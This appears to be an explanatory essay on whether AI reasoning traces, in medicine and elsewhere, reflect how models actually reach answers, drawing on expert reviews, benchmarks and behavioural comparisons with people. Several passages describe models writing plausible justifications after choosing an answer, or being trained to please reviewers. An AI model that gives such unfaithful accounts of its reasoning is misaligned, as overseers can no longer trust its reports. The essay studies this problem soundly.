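If at least one of the ten reviewers declined to endorse a trace, that would be more informative than unanimous endorsement. It would happen with 40 percent of foils and 20 percent of matching traces, so it would halve the odds of a match, lowering the chance to 18 percent. This is the main reason to pay for more reviewers of the same kind, besides protection against a careless one. The organisers can measure how strongly the reviewers' mistakes are related by counting how often all ten endorse the same foil.

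Ten endorsements of ten different traces may add less evidence than they seem to, for a similar reason. If a model habitually picks an answer and then writes a justification for it in good medical prose, all ten traces will share that fault.

### Why a trace and an expert's account might agree anyway

Physicians learn to describe their reasoning partly from textbooks and published cases, and language models learn to write about medicine from much of the same material. Developers also often train models on people's judgements of which responses are better, and this training rewards explanations that readers approve of.

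A physician's description of her thinking may therefore agree with a model's trace because both follow the same published accounts. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's stated reasons were often wrong, so her description could be wrong about her own thinking. The trace could also be wrong about the model's computation, and the two would still agree.

In the calculation above, a common source raises the share of non-matching traces that reviewers endorse. Training on experts' approval could raise it further. If a developer trained a model until physicians endorsed 99 percent of both its matching and its non-matching traces, an endorsement would be no evidence of a match.

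But people can learn a process from a published account as well as a way of talking, as medical students do when they practice written procedures until they become skilled. A physician who first read about the link between petechiae and fat embolism in a book can still reason from one to the other. A model that learns to predict how case reports continue may also have to learn what petechiae suggest. Nwadike and colleagues cite work in which models were trained to write traces whose important steps influence the answer, with gains on mathematics tests. Such training might turn an imitated explanation into a procedure that the model follows.

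This reply shows that a shared process is possible, but not that it is common. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition using the method taught in school, but it adds numbers in a different way. Even if a model did follow the published procedure, it would be reasoning the way physicians say they reason, which may not be how they actually reason.

These possibilities lead to different predictions where experts' descriptions differ from their decisions. The invented physician who rated eight patients gave confusion 40 of her 100 points for importance, although it carried only 10 percent of the weight in her ratings. Suppose that most physicians are like her, and that a model's traces also emphasize confusion. Someone could have the model rate the same patients and calculate how much weight each factor carries in its ratings.

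| Weight of confusion in the model's ratings | What the model has probably learned |
|---|---|
| About 40% | The procedure that physicians describe |
| About 10% | Something closer to what physicians do |
| None | How physicians describe their reasoning, but not how to use it |

A physician who read only the traces would have the same reason to endorse them in all three cases.

### A style for every prompt

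A 2024 study by Savage and colleagues is an early example of how easily a model can produce the reasoning an expert hopes to see. GPT-4 wrote in whichever of four clinical styles the prompt requested, as well as in an ordinary step-by-step style. The researchers tested it on 498 diagnostic exam questions without the multiple-choice options, and tested the older GPT-3.5 on a slightly larger set.

| Style requested | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
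|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

None of GPT-4's clinical styles differed significantly in accuracy from its ordinary one. Physicians who favour different styles could therefore each have recognised their own approach in its answers, depending on which prompt someone chose.

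The styles may have changed how the models reasoned, since a medical student can also reason differently when a teacher asks. GPT-3.5's results are some evidence of this. The model was 9 points less accurate with differential diagnosis than with ordinary steps, and 6 points less accurate with analytic reasoning, so what it wrote, or the instruction to write it, affected its answers. GPT-4's accuracy stayed steady, which is consistent with the styles changing its reasoning or only its wording, and a reader couldn't tell which from the traces.

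### One reviewer and no traces that should fail

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) set out to compare the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 with that of medical experts. The model got 93 of 100 randomly chosen exam questions right. One of the researchers, a practising clinician, reviewed its medical reasoning, and the analysis concentrated on the seven errors. The paper also discusses four of the right answers, one of them at length. In that case, R1 chose an antibiotic for a pregnant woman with a bladder infection by ruling out one drug because of resistance, another because it was needlessly broad and a third because it was unsafe in pregnancy.

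The researchers concluded that R1's reasoning was generally sound, and that its right and wrong answers both showed signs of medical reasoning. They then gave the seven questions R1 got wrong to ChatGPT-4o and told it to write out its thinking before answering. A physician judged whether each trace identified the clinical problem, considered diagnoses that fitted the biology, and followed guidelines in choosing what to do. Six of the seven traces met all three criteria.

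The reviewers therefore found medical reasoning in nearly everything they examined. The study included no foils or human traces, so we don't know how often the same reviewers would have found such reasoning where it was absent. If they would nearly always have found it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Moëll and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single medical expert was a limitation and recommend panels of at least three clinicians for future work.

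One of the seven errors shows how a reviewer can attribute a model's mistake to a human bias that doesn't account for it. The question concerned a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. R1's trace settled on the correct option, that part of the pancreas had developed in the wrong place, but its final answer was that the bowel had failed to open. The paper notes this mismatch, yet the clinician attributed the error to anchoring bias, the tendency to stick with a first impression. R1 may have shown some anchoring along the way, but that can't explain why it gave the wrong answer after reaching the right conclusion.

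### Asking chemists whether a trace is faithful

Five chemists and chemical engineers rated reasoning traces from ether0, a model that designs molecules and predicts reactions, for genuineness, faithfulness and exploration. Under the rating form in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, a trace was faithful if the model had reached its answer from the trace alone and without sudden leaps. It showed exploration if it contained backtracking, self-reflection or other non-linear reasoning. The paper charts the ratings and summarizes the reasoning as generally coherent and progressing logically from question to answer.

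That summary covers what the chemists could judge. They could see whether a trace contained a leap in reasoning, but not whether the model had relied on the trace alone.

An AI judge that reads only the text has the same difficulty. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored traces from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness of the steps, and factual grounding. Its faithfulness scores, which were supposed to reflect hidden shortcuts, correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with its scores for coherence and usefulness. Coherent traces may really be more faithful, but these scores can't establish that, because the judge had little evidence of faithfulness besides the coherence of the argument.

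The ether0 team also trained a second version of the model on the same examples with the reasoning removed, and it did worse on most tasks. This comparison is more informative about the traces than the ratings are. Learning to reason in writing probably helped ether0 reach its answers, although the comparison doesn't show whether any particular trace did. On some tasks, such as changing a molecule to make it more or less soluble, written reasoning brought no clear benefit.

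ether0's training shows how a model can learn the style of reasoning before it learns to solve problems. The team first trained it on about 14,000 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written and another model had shortened. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems on many of the tasks, and the team kept traces that ended in wrong answers. After this stage, an AI judge rated almost all of ether0's reasoning on open-ended tasks as "GREAT", although ether0's accuracy was often very low.

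The developers then trained ether0 on problems, rewarding correct answers in the required format. Its accuracy rose, but its reasoning increasingly included invented chemicals, stray foreign characters and irrelevant thoughts. They filtered out the worst examples before the next round of training. When the filter removed Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones, so they added a second filter for other scripts. People who compared the results preferred the reasoning of the filtered version, which was also a few percentage points more accurate.

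By the time the chemists saw ether0's traces, the developers had therefore selected its training examples partly for how they read. Some of the oddities may even have been useful. In one correct solution, the model apparently hadn't learned the name azaleatin, so it called the compound "quercetin-C", meaning quercetin with an extra methyl group. No chemist would use that name, but it seems to have helped the model keep track of the right molecule.

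A more recent review form has better safeguards. For *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), evaluators compared anonymous traces from two models on problems about crystals, genes and chemical synthesis. They scored five qualities, said how each trace compared with what an expert would expect, and recorded their confidence. They also had a fact sheet giving the correct answer, which helps them catch errors but makes it harder to know whether they are judging the reasoning or the conclusion. A comparison between two models also can't show that either one reasons like an expert.

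### What an error in the reasoning does reveal

Expert review is better at showing whether an AI's answer is right than whether the AI reasons the way humans do. Two physicians on Savage and colleagues' team read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis traces without seeing the questions, the correct answers or the grades. They found false logic in 65 percent of the traces that led to wrong answers and 18 percent of those that led to right ones.

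GPT-4 was right 78 percent of the time in this style, so out of 100 answers we would expect the following.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error found in the trace | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| Error found in the trace | 14 | 14 | 50% |

A clean trace raises the chance of a right answer from 78 to about 89 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A flawed trace lowers it to about 50 percent, dividing the odds by 3.6. Here too, a negative verdict is more informative. A physician who finds a logical error in a model's diagnosis has good reason to work through the case again herself.

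The exact figures are uncertain. The 65 percent probably comes from only about 20 wrong answers. The paper also reports an average of 0.11 errors per trace for right answers, but the average would have to be at least 0.18 if 18 percent of those traces contained an error. If the true share were 11 percent, a flawed trace would lower the chance of a right answer to about 38 percent, but a clean one would still raise it to about 90 percent.

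None of this depends on GPT-4 having reasoned the way it described. Suppose it always chose a diagnosis first and then wrote an argument for it. Its arguments for wrong diagnoses would contain more errors, because the facts of the case don't support those diagnoses. The physicians would find the same pattern if GPT-4 had followed its written steps and made occasional mistakes. Their findings are evidence about the answer, but they are almost equally probable under both accounts of how GPT-4 reached it.

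Some useful signs require no medical judgement. Moëll and colleagues found that the traces for R1's wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for right ones. They suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold, which is premature given only seven wrong answers, but a long trace may be reasonable grounds for checking the answer.

### Scoring traces against experts' own accounts

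Because expert review is slow, some researchers ask experts to write down good reasoning once and then have an AI judge compare traces with it. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, built a test of this kind called MedThink-Bench. It contains 500 difficult medical questions from public collections, with the reasoning for each broken into steps. Two physicians worked on each question, and a third settled any disagreement. A trace's score is

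expert steps that the trace supports / all expert steps.

If the experts listed four steps for the hip patient and the trace supported three, it would score 0.75.

When the AI judge could refer to the experts' steps, its scores correlated with experts' scores for the same traces at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the steps, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27. The judge took less than an hour, while the experts took about 62 hours. A judge that has the steps is therefore a good substitute for an expert who is checking whether a trace covers the expected content.

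The models' reasoning scores had surprisingly little to do with whether their answers were right. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the highest reasoning score of the twelve models, 0.77 from the AI judge and 0.76 from the experts, but it answered only 38 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69 percent, and a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues explain that partly valid reasoning can lead to wrong answers and that flawed reasoning can lead to right ones. They conclude that reasoning scores reflect a model's medical ability better than accuracy does.

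The gap could also mean that the text and the answer are only loosely connected. o3's raw reasoning is hidden, so its score reflects the explanation in its response. The formula also doesn't penalise extra steps, which favours models that mention many things. In one case the judge gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and then rejected.

A check for memorised questions is more informative. Zhou and colleagues estimated that MedGemma-27B had seen about a quarter of the questions in training. On 200 questions that the models had probably not seen, its accuracy fell noticeably, but its reasoning score hardly changed. Memorisation apparently helped the model answer correctly but made little difference to how expert its reasoning looked. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning score would have missed the memorisation.

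*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) treats expert alignment as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is expert-aligned if it relies on the criteria an expert in the field would use. The paper's benchmark covers seven tasks, including predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), classifying exploding stars and judging the politeness of a message.

An AI judge splits an explanation into separate claims and discards any that are irrelevant or have no basis in the case. It groups the rest under the experts' criteria and scores each group by whether it reflects its criterion completely (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim gets the score of its highest-scoring group, or zero if it was discarded, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

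Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives four reasons. It says that the patient is 72, which fully meets a criterion about patients over 65. It mentions a fast pulse but gives no figure, which meets another criterion partly. It also says that the patient seems anxious, which meets none, and it repeats its prediction, which the judge discards. The score is

(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

Expert alignment scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 across six models and four prompting methods, while some scores for politeness and emotion were around 0.9. On most tasks, expert alignment had little or no significant correlation with accuracy. Havaldar and colleagues infer that high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. They may be right, but the same result would appear if the models relied on expert criteria and explained themselves badly, or if the criteria poorly described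 how experts decide. Their paper describes a high score as a sign that a model "thinks like an expert", but the judge sees only what the model wrote.

Both benchmarks use a verbal report of a less reliable kind as the standard for comparison. For MedThink-Bench, physicians wrote out steps for exam questions that came with answers, and agreed on a joint version. The steps give their considered view of how someone ought to reach the answer, which is useful for teaching but is not a record of how anyone made a diagnosis.

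The criteria in T-FIX are further from experts' thinking. To save the experts' time, Havaldar and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 search the published literature and draft a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts across the seven tasks then removed what was wrong, added what was missing and revised the lists until they were satisfied. Like the physician who reads a finished trace, they were reacting to an account a model had already written. A language model trained on the same literature could score well by repeating it, and so could an expert who makes decisions in some other way.

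## Testing for a shared process through behaviour

A physician who endorses a model's reasoning compares its trace with her own account of her thinking, and either can be wrong. Researchers can avoid relying on either by testing behaviour. They choose a situation where the claimed process would lead to one result and a different process to another, then compare what people and models do in it.

School subtraction shows why the choice of situation matters. Suppose two children, Anna and Ben, both answer 45 when asked for 52 − 17. Anna always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger. Ben borrows ten for the units but forgets to take one from the tens.

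| Problem | Right answer | Anna's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 61 − 28 | 33 | 47 | 43 |

The children's answers to 61 − 28 show that they subtract in different ways, though a teacher who saw only their answers to 52 − 17 would think that they subtract in the same way.

### Matching a program to a person

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, recorded people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. In one puzzle, each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit, and D is 5. A solver might start on the right and say that 5 and 5 make 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. She might then move one column left and see that R is odd, because it is the last digit of twice L plus 1. Or she might skip to the column O + E = O, where E must be 9, because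 it can only be 0 or 9 and T is already 0. A program that worked strictly from right to left could find the same solution, but its steps would not match those of someone who skipped ahead.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* that researchers in this tradition coded each remark as an operation and checked it against an independent record of the process. Newell and Simon also knew what steps their programs took, because they had written the programs. A language model's trace may not show the steps the model took, so a test of its process has to use evidence other than the trace's content.

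Pylyshyn proposed looking for evidence of strong equivalence in relative difficulty, intermediate states and errors. If a program uses a person's method, the problems that take it more steps should also take her longer. If someone interrupts them both halfway through the puzzle, they should have worked out the same letters. They should make the same mistakes. These three kinds of evidence depend on the method used, whereas every method that works gives the same right answer.

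### Which problems take longer

Relative difficulty is easy to measure in a model that writes traces, because researchers can count the tokens. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of a model's traces with the time people took on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the model was DeepSeek-R1, and that the correlation averaged 0.57 within the seven reasoning tasks and was 0.97 between the task averages.

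The figure of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points, and the tasks range from short sums to stories about cause and effect. Almost any reasoner would take longer on the stories. The correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times within a task. The pattern seems to be general. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that de Varda and colleagues found it in five more models. The paper also extends the comparison to abduction, or inferring the best explanation for some evidence, as a physician does in diagnosis.

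Critics gave several reasons not to infer a shared method. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Vankov and colleagues found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity was real but concerned how much effort a problem deserves, not the steps for solving it.

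Hu and Wang looked for a finer match in arithmetic by comparing easier and harder versions of problems, such as those with and without carrying, or with two numbers and three. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent results. The larger model's trace lengths also followed a more telling human pattern, in which carrying clearly slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words.

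Trace length measures how much a model writes, which may not reflect how much work the answer took. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the schoolbook explanation of addition but doesn't add that way. If it wrote out that explanation before answering, its traces would still be longer for sums with a carry, just as people take longer over them. A physician's notes also tend to be longer for complicated patients, whether or not they describe how she reached the diagnosis.

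Trace length can still distinguish models whose traces look alike. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which smaller models were trained to imitate the traces of models that had learned by trial and error. The imitators kept the style of extended reasoning, but the average correlation between trace length and the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. A reviewer judging the style could have endorsed both kinds of model.

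Models and people can also respond differently to problems that are hard for both. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed attempts at H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Models tended to write longer reasoning traces for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent about 27 percent longer than people who failed, while models that succeeded had generally written less than models that failed.

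Some people who failed had apparently given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, they typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models kept going, and their failed traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm". The comparison is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, and the pattern was less clear on a task about logical relations. But it shows how a reader could mistake a long trace for thorough work when the model was stuck.

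### Errors that people and models share

Shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared process than shared right answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. In one, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove.

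People got 71 percent of the questions right. Across 22 kinds of question, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model Gemma-4-12B favoured the right answer. For 15 of the 22 kinds, the model's answers matched individual participants' answers about as well as other participants' answers did. Agreement between participants is a useful standard because nobody should expect a model to resemble a person more closely than other people do.

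Small changes that shouldn't matter had large effects on people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79 percent of people realised it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. Models were also sensitive to such changes, and Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. To test this, they identified parts of the models that responded to irrelevant details, such as which food was on the table, and parts that responded to the relations that mattered. Switching off the first set reduced the models' resemblance to people more than switching off the second.

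This is good evidence about why the models resembled people, but the researchers had only the participants' answers, and the stew result has another possible explanation. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because there would be little other reason to mention it. A model trained on stories could have learned to make the same assumption.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for questions that people got wrong more often, but the relationship was weak. With other factors held constant, human accuracy was at most about 2 percentage points lower on questions where the trace was twice as long.

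The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, partly by avoiding mistakes that people made. A resemblance to people found in one model may therefore be absent from a more accurate one.

### Choosing what to find out

Diagnosis involves deciding what to look for and interpreting what turns up. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two with a game. A player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is biased.

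At the start, each button has a 25 percent chance of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the chance for A rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5 percent.

A second red from A raises it to about 52 percent. Because the researchers could calculate these chances exactly, they could also calculate how well a perfect player would do, which was 68 percent on average. They then measured two kinds of loss:

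sampling loss = perfect player's success − success of a perfect reasoner using this player's evidence

inference loss = success of a perfect reasoner using this player's evidence − this player's success

Suppose a player names the right button 60 percent of the time, and a perfect reasoner who saw the same presses would name it 63 percent of the time. The player loses 3 percentage points by misreading the results and another 5 by pressing the wrong buttons.

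The 46 people who finished the game succeeded about 61 percent of the time, roughly as often as the best model. When models reasoned at length, their inference loss fell by 10.9 points on average, but their sampling loss fell by only 3.0. Several models then interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did. But models had a higher sampling loss than people in all 36 combinations of model and setting, and the difference was statistically significant in 35 of them.

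In an exam question, somebody has already examined the hip patient's skin and reported the petechiae, so a trace that interprets her findings well is weak evidence that the model would have identified what to look for.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted the same mathematical description of behaviour to people and models. Its memory parameter, β, sets how much earlier evidence counts. If β is positive, evidence from n rounds ago counts for e^(−βn) of its full value, so when β is 0.5, evidence from two rounds ago counts for 37 percent. If β is negative, the earliest evidence counts most, as when a physician clings to her first impression. Extended reasoning moved the models' fitted values closer to people's.

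The researchers describe these explanations as behavioural. The explanations could fit people and models that work quite differently, just as the weighted sum reproduced a physician's ratings without following her reasoning. The researchers therefore also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B and found that its internal activity tracked the round-by-round changes the explanations predicted. This makes it more likely that the explanations capture something about how that model works, but there was no matching evidence from inside the human players.

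### The structure of spoken and written reasoning

Li and colleagues compared how people and models organise their reasoning. Participants recruited online thought aloud while solving 30 problems that needed no special expertise, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen models generated 450 traces on the same problems. GPT-4.1 then scored each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a step or assessing one's own knowledge.

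Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there after adjusting for length. Awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own knowledge and limits were two of the elements more common in people's transcripts. Li and colleagues conclude that people and models differ mainly in how they monitor and control their reasoning.

The evidence about self-awareness is weaker than it seems. Judging by the paper's averages, people solved about 38 percent of the problems they attempted and models about 80 percent, and people talked more about their limits when they were failing. Among successful attempts, self-awareness was slightly more common in the models' traces than in people's. The standard of success may also have favoured models, because GPT-4.1 judged answers to open-ended problems by comparing them with an answer from Claude.

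The results on logical coherence are more useful to someone reviewing traces. On a scale where 2 means coherence was clearly present, people's transcripts averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong, while models' averaged 1.94 and 1.76. A listener could often have told that a person's reasoning was going wrong, but a model's failed reasoning still seemed coherent. A lack of checking was a better warning sign, since models devoted 71 percent less of their reasoning to checking individual steps when they got the answer wrong.

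Some of the differences between people and models may come from comparing speech with writing, because people who think aloud leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a model could imitate students thinking aloud. They had 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems, and they told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," then reconstructed the problem and worked through a solution. Giving it more information about the problem made its remarks even longer and more coherent.

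GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. It put their average chance of getting the next step right at 69 percent, or 83 percent when it had more information, but they got about 36 percent right. The study used a simple instruction and few students, and a model that imitates a novice badly might still solve problems as a person would. But the result is a reason to be suspicious of neat, complete traces, which resemble worked solutions in a textbook much more than recordings of someone thinking.

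### Tests in medicine

Many researchers believe that expert diagnosticians rely on schemas, which are reusable patterns that link a complaint to its likely causes and to the findings that distinguish them. A physician who uses schemas should reason in similar ways about similar patients. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) looked for this consistency in 750 traces that five models wrote about 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts.

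GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph, with lines connecting findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against. Patel then scored how similar the graphs were, from 0 to 1. Graphs for similar cases averaged 0.475 and graphs for dissimilar cases 0.472, so the traces showed almost no sign of shared schemas. When GPT-5.4 converted the same trace twice, the two graphs scored about 0.83, so the measure could detect similarity.

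However, about 89 percent of the score came from the general form of the graphs, and very little from their medical content. Even two graphs of the same trace scored only 0.43 on content. The groups of "similar" cases were also broad. One contained five cases of unusual lung diseases, and a physician might well reason differently about each. No physicians worked through the cases for comparison, and Patel acknowledges that the models may have schemas that the graphs did not show. Still, anyone who has approved a model's trace about one patient would be wise to read its traces about several similar patients.

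In script concordance testing, physicians rate how a new fact should change a judgement. A question about the hip patient might read: "You are thinking of fat embolism. You then find petechiae on her chest. How does this affect your diagnosis?" Answers range from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers first, and a physician's score depends on how many of them chose the same answer. If six of ten experts choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0, an answer of +2 earns a full mark and +1 earns half a mark (3/6).

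McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models tests of this kind, and Patel reports that the models did markedly worse on them than on standard benchmarks. A model may therefore write a sensible trace that leads from petechiae to fat embolism and still misjudge how much the petechiae should change the likelihood of that diagnosis. A low score does not prove that a model uses different facts from the experts, because it would also lose marks for adjusting the likelihood in the right direction but by too much.

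Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases in stages, from listing possible diagnoses to choosing tests, making a final diagnosis and planning treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the list of possible diagnoses, where the rate of failing to get it completely right was often above 80 percent. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one diagnosis too soon, while clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them.

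The scoring could explain part of this gap. A model got full credit only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a question offers ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 90 percent of the time, it will get the whole list right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the paper's statistical analysis, accuracy on the list and accuracy on the final diagnosis differed by about 21 percentage points. The models also had more information by the time they gave a final diagnosis, and the researchers had left optional reasoning settings off. Since no physicians took the test, we don't know whether they would have shown the same gap.

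A reviewer should not assume that a model that correctly diagnoses fat embolism reached the diagnosis from the list of candidates in its trace. The model may be much better at naming the disease than at listing candidates before it knows the answer.

### How far the comparisons reach

Most of the human data in these studies come from students and people recruited online, and none of the direct comparisons recorded physicians diagnosing patients. Practice changes how people work, so experts may differ from lay people at least as much as models do. Comparing a model with online volunteers therefore may not show whether it reasons like a physician.

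The claim must also state its level of detail, as it must in an expert review. The models in Wang's study found the same puzzles hard as people did, but differed from people in when they stopped. That counts against a claim that models and people follow the same procedure from beginning to end, but not against a claim that the same features make a puzzle hard for both. Similarly, a model could consider the hip patient's petechiae first and her surgery second, and still give both the weight a physician gives them.

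Many of the models tested are already old. GPT-4.1 simulated the chemistry students, and most of the models in Li and colleagues' comparison were small open-weight ones. Newer models may be better at choosing evidence or listing diagnoses, and they may resemble people less. Anyone relying on such a test should repeat it on the model they intend to use.

### Three predictions about the hip patient

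The process described in the differential-diagnosis passage about the hip patient could be tested in this way. In the passage, breathlessness after surgery suggests six conditions, and the petechiae then favour fat embolism. A model that describes this process without following it might have learned that petechiae after hip surgery mean fat embolism, and add the list of conditions because physicians expect one. The two possibilities lead to different predictions.

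1. **Before anyone mentions the petechiae.** Give the model the notes without the skin examination and ask what could be wrong. If surgery brings fat embolism to mind, the model should already list it, perhaps below pulmonary embolism. If only the petechiae bring it to mind, the model should often leave it out.

2. **When the petechiae have another cause.** Add that the spots were there before the fall and that the patient has very few platelets, the blood cells that help to stop bleeding. A model that weighs the petechiae as evidence should become less confident in fat embolism and turn back to the other conditions. A model that has only learned the association should still favour fat embolism.

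3. **When the model chooses what to ask.** Give it only the operation and the breathlessness, and let it request one finding at a time. If it is comparing candidates, its questions should depend on which ones are still likely. If it learns that the breathlessness began a minute after an injection of antibiotics, it should ask next about wheezing or a fall in blood pressure, which would suggest anaphylaxis. A model that isn't comparing candidates should ask much the same questions whatever it learns.

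Several physicians should do the same tasks first, without seeing any traces. If they don't list fat embolism until they hear about the petechiae, the first prediction is wrong about them and can't be used to judge the model. The researchers should also use several patients with different details, in case the model remembers this one. They should run each version repeatedly to see how much the model's answers vary by chance.

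A model that behaved like the physicians on all three tasks could still be using a different method, perhaps a large set of more detailed associations. But it would be responding to the same considerations in the same circumstances, which is enough for many purposes. A model that stayed just as confident in its diagnosis of fat embolism after being told that the petechiae were there before the fall would not be using them as a physician does, even if every reviewer had endorsed its trace.
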